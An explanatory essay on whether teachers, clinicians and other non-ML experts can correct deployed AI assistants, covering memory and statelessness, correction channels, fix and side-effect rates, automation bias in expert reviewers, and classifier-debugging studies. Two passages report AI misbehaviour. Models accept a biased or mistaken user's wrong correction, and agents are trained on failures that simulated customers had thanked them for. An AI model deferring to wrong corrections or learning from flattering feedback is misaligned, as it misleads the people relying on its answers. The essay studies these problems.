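# Can domain experts without machine-learning training reliably correct deployed AI assistants?

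## What it means to correct an assistant that is already in use

An AI assistant is a computer program built on a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to reply to the text it receives. Teachers use assistants to answer pupils' questions and mark work, and clinicians use them to search evidence and draft notes. Most of these users are domain experts, meaning they are skilled in the field where the assistant is used but have no training in machine learning. They see the assistant's mistakes in daily use and often know the right answer.

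A correction is anything a domain expert supplies to change how the assistant behaves later. It may be a rewritten answer, a rule, a label, a demonstration or just a judgement of right or wrong. Many products now accept corrections in some form. Whether a correction works depends on what the product does with it, which the expert can rarely see from the chat window.

### The parts of a deployed assistant

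Developers deploy a model when they put it into regular use, normally after its training is over. Training sets the model's parameters (also called weights), the millions or billions of numbers that determine its replies, and these usually don't change after deployment. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, called language models in use "static artifacts". Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, similarly wrote that AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks in several steps, start from zero on a difficult request even if they resolved it the day before.

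The assistant has some simpler parts around the model. The organisation that runs it writes standing instructions, such as "answer at the level of a twelve-year-old". It may also supply stored documents, for instance a syllabus or a hospital's guidelines, and a search step that selects passages relevant to each question. The program joins the instructions, the passages and the conversation so far into one long text and sends it to the model. This text and the model's parameters are the only information the model uses to answer.

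The model also retains nothing after a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, so the program has to send the full conversation with every request. OpenAI tells developers that each request is "independent and stateless". Both companies can store a conversation on their servers so that programmers don't have to resend it, but the stored text belongs only to that conversation and doesn't change the model.

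Correcting an assistant in conversation does not change the underlying model. When a teacher tells the assistant that its answer is wrong, the next reply is right because the program sends the model the whole conversation, including the teacher's objection. If a pupil opens a new conversation the next morning, the old mistake returns because the model is the same and the objection is no longer included. Even if the assistant promised to remember the correction, generating that promise did not change the model.

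Stored documents do not solve the problem by themselves. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes memory software, ran 97 simulated banking tasks four times each. One version of the agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. Using the model Mistral Large, it failed 84 of the tasks on all four attempts. Its success rate did not improve with repetition, as expected for an agent that retained nothing.

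With memory on, ChatGPT and Claude keep notes from earlier chats and draw on them in later ones, so a correction saved in those notes can outlast its conversation. Memory is more restricted in many of the places where domain experts work. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists memory as on by default for personal plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise plans. Organisations with a public-sector agreement, or with one under the American health-privacy law HIPAA, cannot use it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists its newer "improved memory" as off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and warns users who turn it on not to enter patient information.

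Memory is also specific to each user. In Claude, one nurse's correction does not reach the nurse on the next shift, and the organisation's owners can neither view nor edit individual users' memories. The correction is also unlikely to affect later versions of the model. OpenAI, for example, does not by default train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces.

Keeping an assistant's parameters fixed is a choice, and there are decent reasons for it. Tablan and colleagues name the cost of training equipment, the risk that new training wipes out old skills, and the new safety evaluation that every update needs. Another reason is that users' reactions are unreliable training signals, since a model that learned from every remark would also learn from polite ones. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on the day's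 attempts that a judge had accepted as good, in some versions by reading simulated users' reactions. Over 97 two-week runs on a shopping task, runs with a larger share of failed attempts in their training data tended to end worse (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). In a customer-service task, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done the job, and 80% of the attempts used for training were failures for which they had thanked it.

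### Three channels

A correction therefore needs a technical route to later behaviour, or channel. Researchers have concentrated on three.

Retrieval memory is a store of corrections, rules or documents. For each new case, a search step fetches the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The model itself does not change.

Weight editing makes a small, calculated change to the model's parameters, meant to alter one fact or behaviour. It needs no search when a user asks a question, because the change is in the model itself.

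Fine-tuning means training the model further, in this case on corrected examples. One complaint rarely provides enough examples, so experts or developers have to collect or generate more.

The channels differ in speed. In *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use "correction lag" for the time between feedback and the point at which the system consistently gives corrected answers to related questions. A stored entry can take effect with the next question, while retraining leaves the error in place until the new version is ready.

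An organisation can also add the correction to the standing instructions. Every correction then goes into every request, and the model has to work out which ones apply, because there is no search to select them as there is with a retrieval memory.

### Scope, fix rate and side effects

If a correction reaches the assistant, there are three separate questions to check, which people often conflate: whether the corrected case changed, whether similar cases changed, and whether unrelated cases stayed the same. A program that only stored one question with its new answer would pass the first test but be nearly useless.

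The scope of a correction is the set of future cases to which it should apply. Mitchell and colleagues defined the scope of a change to a language model as all the inputs whose true answer the change affects. In their example, someone updates a model with the fact that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister. The scope includes different wordings of the question of who the prime minister is. It also includes items that don't look much like the original correction but whose right answers follow from it, such as a question about which country Johnson leads and a true-or-false item about whether Theresa May is prime minister.

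Near-scope cases resemble the cases in scope, but the correction should not apply to them. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) includes test questions of this kind. One of its corrections asks for a code snippet with no explanation in reply to specific coding questions about Python. A request to write a queue in Python is in scope. A question about whether Python or Julia, another programming language, is more popular for language processing is near-scope, because it mentions Python but a code snippet would not answer it. A question about the Haitian revolution is clearly out of scope.

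Experts seldom state the intended scope of a correction, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. A clinician who changes "ibuprofen" to "paracetamol" in one draft might intend the change for this patient, for all patients with kidney disease, or for everyone over 75. The same result could score well under one interpretation and badly under another, so someone has to settle the scope before scoring begins.

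After that, two rates describe the outcome:

fix rate = in-scope errors that are gone after the correction ÷ in-scope errors before it

side-effect rate = out-of-scope answers that got worse ÷ all out-of-scope answers

A side effect is an unwanted change in behaviour outside the correction's scope, including in cases that fall just outside it. Both rates should come from held-out cases, meaning test cases that nobody used in making the correction.

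The side-effect rate is closely related to a measure from research on weight editing. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) defines *locality* as the share of out-of-scope answers that stay the same after an edit, so one minus locality is the share that changed. That works for short factual answers, but a chat assistant may word the same correct answer differently each time, so for chat assistants it makes more sense to count the answers that went from right to wrong.

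A medical system illustrates how the two rates can differ. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested a program, FD-SCoPE, on a table of 159 records of cancer-immunotherapy trials. They simulated an expert's corrections by supplying the reference answers to 299 questions, from which the program derived reusable rules. On 1,201 held-out questions, the average F1 score, which penalises both missing and surplus items, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. For questions about dosing schedules, it rose from 21.0% to 93.1%.

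Performance got worse on one group of questions. On 17 questions about anti-VEGF agents, drugs that hinder the growth of a tumour's blood vessels, the score fell from 100% to 5.9% because the program had reused a rule from a neighbouring group. The correction wrongly changed the answers to almost all of these near-scope questions. They made up only 1.4% of the held-out questions, so the drop had little effect on the average, but a clinician who asked mainly about those drugs would have received mostly wrong answers.

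*COUNTERMEM* (2026) deliberately includes look-alike tasks, in which a familiar correction is wrong for the new request. The system of the same name, which attaches explicit conditions to its stored corrections, found guidance in its memory for 91.5% of these tasks and solved 49.8% of them. ReasoningBank, a rival memory system, solved 36.4%. Finding a similar old case was clearly easier than solving the new task, though some failures may not have come from misapplied corrections.

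### A week of 1,000 questions

Small side-effect rates do more damage than they seem to, because most of what an assistant does lies outside the scope of any one correction. Suppose a mathematics assistant gets 1,000 questions a week. When it divides both sides of an inequality by a negative number, it often fails to reverse the sign, so that −3x < 12 becomes x < −4 instead of x > −4. Forty questions a week involve this step, and the assistant gets 20 of them wrong. After a teacher supplies the rule, it gets 18 of the 20 right in a comparable week, a fix rate of 90%.

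That leaves 960 questions outside the correction's scope. Suppose the assistant answered all of them correctly before, and the correction makes 2% of those answers wrong, or about 19. For example, a pupil who asks about 3x < −12 might now get an answer with the inequality sign reversed, because the problem contains a negative number.

| Questions per week | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
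| In scope (40) | 20 | 2 |
| Out of scope (960) | 0 | about 19 |
| All (1,000) | 20 | about 21 |

The teacher has repaired 18 answers and broken 19. To repair more answers than it breaks, the correction would need a side-effect rate below 18 ÷ 960, or about 1.9%. The limit gets stricter as the original error gets rarer. If the assistant had been getting only five of the 40 wrong, even fixing all five would not offset the answers broken at a side-effect rate above roughly 0.5%.

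The teacher probably wouldn't notice either, because someone who tries 20 randomly chosen unrelated questions after this correction has about a two-in-three chance of getting only right answers.

Counting errors ignores how serious each one is. A hospital might gladly accept a correction that introduces 19 clumsy sentences if it eliminates 18 wrong doses. Side effects should therefore be weighed by severity, which requires finding them first.

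Summary scores can hide the same problem. Stephan and colleagues tested methods on 100 pieces of feedback, half written by themselves and half by OpenAI's model GPT-4. They scored each method on how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied and how much its behaviour changed elsewhere. Putting the feedback into the prompt of a small model scored 0.68 for following it and 0.50 for unwanted change, while their own fine-tuning method scored 0.56 and 0.15. The overall score averages the first number with one minus the second. It is less informative than the separate scores because it weights them equally, although requests where the feedback applies and requests where it doesn't are not equally common in real traffic. A similar average for the mathematics correction would be (0.90 + 0.98) ÷ 2 = 0.94, which is an excellent score even though the assistant now makes one more mistake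 a week.

### What "reliably" has to mean

Experts can reliably correct an assistant if most of those who try, not only the best, produce corrections with a high fix rate on held-out cases and few side effects. Acceptable levels of each depend on the use. At a minimum, a correction should remove more harm than it adds, and in medicine it should remove much more.

Experts also need a way to learn what their corrections did. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews systems that let users correct a model through explanations, and repeats a list of design principles from earlier work. Two of these are that changes should be easy to reverse and that the system should make clear what effect the feedback had. Both would have helped the mathematics teacher. Another principle is that the system should always act on feedback, because users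 who see theirs ignored may stop giving it. This is harder to accept without reservation when a well-meant correction can spoil 19 good answers.

Several of these experiments could not have tested the condition about most experts. The corrections to FD-SCoPE came from an answer key, Kongsilp's users were simulated, and the feedback in *RLVF* came from machine-learning researchers and a language model. Such well-formed corrections are a fair test of a channel, but a teacher with ten minutes between lessons may write something vaguer or far too broad, or may "correct" an answer that was right. Averages over experts can also mislead. If half of them reach a fix rate of 95% and the other half 35%, the mean is 65%, but half the classrooms still have an assistant that makes most of its old mistakes.

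## How well experts notice errors and say what should change

A correction can fail before it reaches any feedback channel because the expert doesn't notice the error, or notices it but writes something the system can't use. Researchers have measured missed errors much better than unusable corrections, mostly by planting errors in AI output and counting how many the reviewers miss.

### Noticing

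In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area would notice and correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study, each physician received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 addressed all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

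Some physicians who missed an error had still edited the draft. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), another summary, reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of faulty drafts without any edit. They sent 65% to 75% with the error still in them, so in at least one case in five a physician changed something else but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the expert has checked the rest of the text, and so is sending a draft unchanged, although a product might well count that as approval.

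These numbers are bad for patients but somewhat better for correcting an assistant, because someone only has to notice a recurring error once. Five to seven physicians caught each of the four errors, so a clinic that pooled its physicians' corrections would have learned of all four. But 13 to 15 physicians missed each one, so a system that followed the majority would have kept them all.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. Training in the use of AI doesn't reliably prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. Half got the advice unaltered, and the other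 half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The group given the altered advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group. Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, so the gap on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large as the overall gap. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped a little.

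Experience in the field helps experts notice errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that seemed to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. No AI produced the suggestions, so the experiment measured how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

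One large study seems to point the other way. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs each of skin conditions and asked for their three most likely diagnoses, with and without an AI's suggestion. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT report on the study, wrote that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance". Lay people had the simpler task of telling melanomas from harmless moles, and their accuracy fell by 21 percentage points when a wrong suggestion came with a language model's explanation.

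However, wrong advice could not lower the physicians' accuracy much, because unaided they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, no doubt partly because they had a photograph and no patient to examine. A physician who rejects the assistant's wrong diagnosis may also enter a different wrong one, which only gives the assistant a new mistake to learn. Better evidence that expertise protects people comes from 320 medical students to whom Xu and colleagues gave the same task. The students followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

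Teachers also let AI errors through. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that researchers showed 1,300 teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong grade, telling some that an AI had given the grade and others that a teacher had. When the grade was too harsh, the "grading fairness gap", roughly how far the grade remained from a fair one, was 22% larger under the AI label. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology. Schools might well choose these teachers to look after an assistant.

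*AI Knows Best?* (2025) measures more directly how often educators err when the AI does. It compares tutors with crowd workers, people who do small online jobs for pay, on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors who saw only the label were wrong 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. Some would have erred anyway, but participants who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on the same questions. The tutors' advantage over the crowd workers was no longer significant when the AI gave written reasons for its label.

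*For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. Checking may have worked so well there because a misheard word often looks odd in its sentence. A language model's mistakes are harder to spot because they usually read smoothly. According to the same review, omissions are harder still, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

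Outside studies that plant errors, the available figures mostly count the errors experts found, not the ones they missed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of those who used AI note-taking said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documents. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of their documents, and 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. A doctor in the last group may have an excellent assistant or may not be reading closely, and we can't tell which from a survey.

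Two changes to how assistants present their answers look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. Half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each case that summarised ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light can only help if the other models don't make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

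The other change is to have experts commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In the dermatology study, physicians who saw the AI's answer first were more often "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. The increase was largest, 19 points, for those who also read a language model's explanation, but that figure is uncertain because each condition had only about 19 physicians. Answering first is easy to do, but it takes up some of the time that a ready-made draft was supposed to save.

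### Putting the correction into words

An expert who notices an error usually responds by writing another prompt, because people who use ChatGPT or a similar product in its ordinary form can't retrain the model or set up a search over their own textbooks. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (Šekrst and Kovačić, 2026) describes the wording of the prompt as the only control that most teachers and students have.

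One study used sentences based on the homework of biotechnology students who were learning professional English. Five of the sentences were grammatical but used lay terms, such as "fat-liking colored substance" for a lipophilic pigment. When a generic prompt asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to find, correct and explain all errors, it caught 4 of the 18 terms that needed replacing. A language instructor then wrote a prompt that named the discipline and the lesson topic and asked for attention to terminology and register, the style that suits a professional text. With that prompt, GPT-4o caught 17 of the 18. The number of missed terms fell from 14 to 1, a fix rate of about 93%.

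This is an impressive result for a few lines of text, and the instructor needed no knowledge of machine learning to write them. But the test was small and somewhat favored the prompt. The topic was lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes, and "lycopene" was one of the missing terms, so the prompt gave away part of the answer. The comparison covered only the five sentences with lay terms, so it didn't measure how often, if at all, the prompt would make the model replace plain words that were fine. The prompt also came from a single instructor, so the result shows what a well-chosen instruction can do but not how many teachers would have chosen it.

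The teacher also has to know that an instruction is needed. GPT-4o returned one of the sentences with small stylistic changes and no objection to its vocabulary. A student would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and a busy teacher might not have seen the exchange. A better model can make the correction unnecessary. In a separate round with the generic prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 of the 19 target terms and GPT-4o caught two.

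Experts find it harder to write rules for a system than to react to a case. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a three-person team at an American university for 12 weeks while it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The domain experts were the university's teaching consultants. The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but dropped the plan because recording might have put lecturers off and harmed the trust the service depends on. Instead, they built a simulated lecturer, and 18 experts typed replies to its questions, producing over 130 conversations.

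The experts could give good answers to concrete questions, but not for long. One managed two or three conversations at a sitting before the questions became repetitive. Experts also felt that short typed replies left out much of the reasoning behind their advice. The developers judged 130 conversations too few for training, so they generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style, but didn't have time to evaluate these directly. Most of the chatbot's training data therefore consisted of imitations of the experts' work that no expert had reviewed.

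The developers also needed criteria for a second language model to use when scoring the chatbot's replies. Their own draft, based on advice they had found online, was too generic. In three workshops, each with two experts, the experts made the criteria more descriptive and closer to what a teaching consultant would look for. But they kept judging the chatbot instead of the criteria, and one needed some time "to figure out what we were actually doing". When the team later asked experts to rate whole conversations and justify each rating, the work was so tedious that the developers took it over, trusting that they had learned how the experts would decide.

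This was one team at one university, and the experts were shaping a chatbot before its release, with paid hours and a project manager. A nurse who corrects an assistant during a shift has neither. The nurse would probably have more difficulty with abstract criteria, but should still be able to say what a good answer to a particular question looks like.

### Standards that move

The workshops also showed that experts don't start with a finished standard. When they saw real chatbot replies next to the scoring model's ratings, they disagreed with some of the ratings, so they clarified the wording and adjusted the scales, though only slightly. They had no way to rerun the scoring after an edit. One expert asked for a tool that would let them change a phrase, see the new score, and change it again. With such a tool, the experts' standards might have settled quickly or changed much more.

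Shifting criteria complicate the collection of corrections over months. A teacher who first asks for shorter feedback may decide, after reading forty short comments, that weaker pupils need longer ones. Her later corrections then contradict her earlier ones, though both were sincere. If the assistant were tested against her September answers, it would lose marks for doing what she wants in November. Someone has to date the corrections and revisit the old ones when the standard changes, which is the kind of dull work that Szymanski and colleagues saw experts tire of.

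### What the expert has to know

The language instructor's prompt worked because it included information the model lacked about which course the students were taking. An experiment on AI agents suggests that such knowledge matters more than skill in giving feedback. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models attempt customer service and online shopping tasks. An "expert" marked the wrong steps in each attempt, explained what was wrong with each and gave the right action. The researchers then trained the models on this material. The expert was itself a language model, Gemma 4 31B, so the experiment can help show what a correction should contain but can't show what people are able to write.

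When shown the same mistakes, models trained only on the explanations did better than models trained only on the right actions in all eight pairings of model and task. The average gap was five percentage points, but one pairing had a gap of almost 18 points and the other seven averaged about three. The consistent advantage is a reason for products to include the question "What was wrong with this?" as well as "What should it have been?"

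In the main set-up, the expert's explanations relied on privileged information that the models in training did not have, including reference actions, the customer's situation and the criteria for success. When the expert lacked this information, the success of three smaller models on the customer-service tasks fell by 7.5 percentage points on average. Removing the expert's detailed guidance on what counts as a mistake, while keeping the privileged information, lowered success by only about 2.7 points, and one of the three models did no worse.

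Human experts rarely have an answer key like the reference actions, but they often have the equivalent of the customer's situation. If the result carries over to people, a hospital would gain more from showing doctors the patient's record next to the assistant's draft than from sending them on a course about writing good feedback. This is a guess based on one model's critiques, but both options are cheap enough to try.

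Much of what experts know is also local. *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (2025) describes interviews with 57 secondary teachers in Sweden and Australia, all with experience of generative AI. They spent their effort checking, changing and rejecting its output, and one complained that "it doesn't know my students". A correction based on such knowledge may apply to only one class, and its wording may not show this. Clinicians create the same difficulty when they edit a draft to add facts that the model was never given.

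### When the expert is wrong

Experts sometimes "correct" an assistant that was right, and the assistant may then accept the wrong correction. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports a test of six models on 1,273 medical exam cases with simulated patients. Holding a conversation instead of answering a single question changed the models' accuracy by at most six percentage points, but the accuracy of all six fell markedly when the simulated patients had biased beliefs.

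A mistaken clinician might sway an assistant more than a mistaken patient would, because clinicians use the right terms and often give a reason. The study did not test this. It also covered only single consultations, where an assistant that accepts a wrong correction gets one diagnosis wrong. If the correction also changes the assistant's later behaviour, it can cause errors in every similar case, and a test that treats the expert's answer as correct will score the change as a perfect fix.

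An assistant that always rejected corrections would be no better. Experts often know things that are newer than the model's training, such as a guideline that changed last month, and these corrections are among the most useful. But within the conversation, a confident specialist who is right can look the same as one who is wrong, and the model has no independent way to tell which is which. Its agreement is therefore no evidence that the correction is sound. The clinician has to check it against the current guideline or ask a colleague, and even then doctors sometimes contradict each other.

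## What happened when ordinary users corrected text and image classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam". Researchers let untrained people correct classifiers well before today's chat assistants existed. Classifiers are far simpler than assistants, which makes the effect of a correction easier to see. Each answer is right or wrong, so anyone with an answer key can count how many answers a correction fixed and how many it made wrong.

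Most participants in these experiments were students or people paid to take part in online studies. The tasks needed only everyday knowledge, such as the difference between hockey and baseball, so the participants usually knew the right answer. Like most teachers and clinicians, the majority had no training in machine learning.

### An email sorter with visible reasons

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, presented EluciDebug, an email program that sorts messages into folders, shows the words behind each decision and lets the user change them. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a message about hockey from her colleague Bob to go into her sports folder. If all she could do was move the message, the program might learn that everything from Bob is about sport. With this approach, which they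 call explanatory debugging, she can tell the program that "hockey" is the word that matters.

Under this approach, users should be able to undo a correction easily and see its effects, and the system should always act on feedback. Teso and colleagues later repeated these three principles. The approach also calls for explanations that are accurate and complete without overwhelming users, who should be able to make corrections by changing the explanation itself.

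These principles conflict, since nobody would read a complete explanation of a classifier that uses thousands of words. Kulesza and colleagues therefore chose a very simple kind of classifier and started it with only the ten words that best separated the folders. Users could add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down to change a word's importance, and they could undo as many changes as they liked. After each change, the program put a grey background behind every message whose predicted folder had just switched.

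### How repairing one message can misfile another

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a method that estimates from a message's words how probable it is that the message belongs in a given folder:

P(folder | message) = P(folder) × P(message | folder) ÷ P(message)

P(folder) is the share of all filed messages that are in that folder. P(message | folder) is the probability of finding these particular words in a message from the folder. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another, so it simply multiplies their probabilities together, once for each time a word occurs. It gets each word's probability by counting:

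P(word | folder) = (count of the word in the folder + p) ÷ (count of all words in the folder + sum of p for all words)

The number p is normally 1, which stops a word that has never appeared in a folder from reducing the whole product to zero. EluciDebug also uses p for corrections. When a user drags a word's bar up, the program raises p for that word and folder, as if the word had already occurred there more often. When the user files more messages, the program recalculates p so that the correction doesn't fade.

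With two folders, P(message) is the same for both and cancels out, which leaves the odds:

odds of hockey to baseball = [P(hockey) ÷ P(baseball)] × [P(word 1 | hockey) ÷ P(word 1 | baseball)] × [P(word 2 | hockey) ÷ P(word 2 | baseball)] × …

Each word multiplies the odds of hockey by its own factor. The program predicts hockey if the final odds are above 1 and baseball if they are below 1.

Suppose a message about a baseball team mentions the playoffs. Based on the other evidence, the odds that the message is about hockey rather than baseball are 1 to 6. The word "playoffs" is more common in the hockey folder, so it multiplies those odds by 3. The result is 3 to 6, or 1 to 2, so the program correctly chooses baseball.

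The user then opens another message, about hockey, that the program has wrongly put under baseball. Its other evidence gives odds of 1:4 for hockey, so its overall odds of hockey are 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The user reasonably decides that "playoffs" should count for more and drags the bar until the factor is 9. This raises the message's odds to 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 and moves it to hockey. But it also raises the baseball message's odds to 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5, so the program now wrongly puts that message under hockey, even though the user never touched it.

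Raising the factor from 3 to 9 moves from baseball to hockey every message that contains the word once and whose other evidence lies between 1:9 and 1:3. This corrects the hockey messages in that range but misfiles the baseball messages, which had been right. If a message contains the word twice, its factor goes from 9 to 81, so the change can overcome much stronger evidence for baseball. In this case, a factor of 5 would have put both messages in the right folder, with odds of 1.25 for the hockey message and about 0.83 for the baseball message. But a user who didn't know about the baseball message would have no reason to stop at 5. The grey background would mark the switch, and a user who spotted that one grey line in a long list could reverse it with the undo button.

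### What EluciDebug's users achieved

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people from a university and the local community, none of whom had gone beyond an introductory programming course. Each participant got ten filed messages from online discussion groups, five about hockey and five about baseball, and 1,185 unfiled ones. They had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages by putting them in the right folder.

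| Average per participant | Labels only | Labels and words |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | – | 61 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| F1 score with the limited word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score with all words, using only the labels | 0.94 | 0.87 |

People who could change words ended with a better classifier than the other group, although they made fewer changes (about 108 each, compared with 182). Each of their changes raised the F1 score by an average of 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the other group. The paper's main claim, that its approach let people correct mistakes up to twice as efficiently, is based on this difference.

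The other headline result is a 52% gain in understanding. Participants read 12 short messages and said which category a classifier would choose for each, and why. The group that had used the full program was much better at noticing non-obvious words that influenced the choice. However, the researchers let this group consult a chart of important words during the test, which may explain part of the gain. Most people in both groups gave no correct answers about the effect of folder size, even though the full program displayed it in every explanation.

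However, Kulesza and colleagues later retrained each participant's classifier on every word in the messages that the participant had labelled, ignoring any changes to words. The table's last row shows that the people who had only labelled messages then had the best classifiers. The ten-word limit had kept the explanations short, but it had also prevented the program from using most of the information those 182 labels provided. The word controls may also have discouraged labelling. Three people with the full program labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

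The study's F1 scores combine the errors users fixed with the errors they introduced, so they don't show how many correctly filed messages each change misfiled. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, reported that some users' corrections in their earlier experiments had made the predictions worse overall. Their remedy was a forerunner of EluciDebug that let users ask questions such as why a message would go to a certain folder, and then change the answer.

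### When changing words did not help

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, doubted that corrections of this kind improve a classifier in general. They suspected that quick feedback encourages people to fix the immediate problem and overlook everything else. They tested this with interactive feature selection, in which a person decides which words a classifier may use, in this case to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

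In their first experiment, they studied how people decide by showing 100 crowd workers 56 words each and asking whether each word was relevant to the task. Beside each word were two scores that the researchers had made up. They presented the scores as estimates of how well the classifier would do with and without the word, but there was no classifier. For "amazing", the scores were 52 with the word and 94 without it, so participants had to choose between the scores and common sense.

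People usually relied on common sense over the scores. In a statistical model of their decisions, the emotional strength of a word counted about three times as much as the difference in scores. People also took longer to decide when the two conflicted. The experiment can't show whether the decisions were good, because they didn't change anything.

The second experiment used real classifiers. Its 25 participants were machine-learning practitioners who had all taken at least one course in the subject or built models themselves. Each received a classifier trained on 400 reviews and judged the 56 words most informative about a review's tone. If a participant called a word irrelevant, the program removed it, retrained the classifier and updated the scores. On average, participants removed 28 of the 56 words.

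Participants saw scores from a development set of 100 reviews, used only to give feedback during the work. The average F1 score on these reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807, so a typical participant would have seen steady progress. On 2,500 test reviews that had played no part in the work, the average fell from 0.774 to 0.763. This fall was small enough to be chance, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the participants' changes had no significant effect. The classifiers had overfit the development set, improving on those 100 reviews without getting better at judging reviews in general.

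Training in machine learning did not enable these participants to improve their classifiers reliably. They weighed the words and scores almost exactly as the crowd workers had. They were more consistent with one another, but their classifiers got better or worse seemingly at random. Even when a classifier ended up better, its test performance had risen and fallen along the way, and the researchers found nothing that distinguished the successful participants. The experiment had no untrained group working on real classifiers, so laypeople might have done even worse. But it gives little reason to hope that a course in machine learning would enable a teacher to edit word lists reliably.

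Wu and colleagues also cast some doubt on EluciDebug's results. They point out that EluciDebug has no separate development set, so its users could fit the program to the same messages used to measure its accuracy.

A session of 56 words is short, so Wu and colleagues also simulated users who kept proposing changes until the program had rejected 1,000 in a row. The 97,200 runs covered film reviews, tweets and spam, with several types of classifier and different amounts of training data. Some simulated users accepted a change only if the score improved, some judged changes by the emotional strength of the words, and some combined the two as the practitioners had. None of these rules reliably improved performance on test data.

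One of the simulated strategies resembles what a domain expert does with an assistant. The simulated user took the document that the classifier had got most badly wrong, changed words until the answer was right, and then kept or discarded all the changes together. This strategy did no better or worse than the others and brought no significant improvement on average. The researchers had expected it to do worst because it concentrates on single cases.

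Wu and colleagues tested only the choice of words for simple text classification, and they say explicitly that they are not dismissing interactive machine learning. Their participants saw a score and a few examples but no explanation of how the classifier worked, and the researchers acknowledge that EluciDebug's users did improve with explanations. The program also applied every decision exactly, though it could have treated each one as a hint that might be wrong. People might attend more to the scores if the classifier were their own.

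The set-up also gave participants little chance of success. The classifier used about 6,460 words and short phrases, and participants could affect at most 56 of them. They could only remove words, so they couldn't teach the classifier anything new. Removing "best" would presumably have left phrases such as "the best" in place.

### Marking the words that give a topic away

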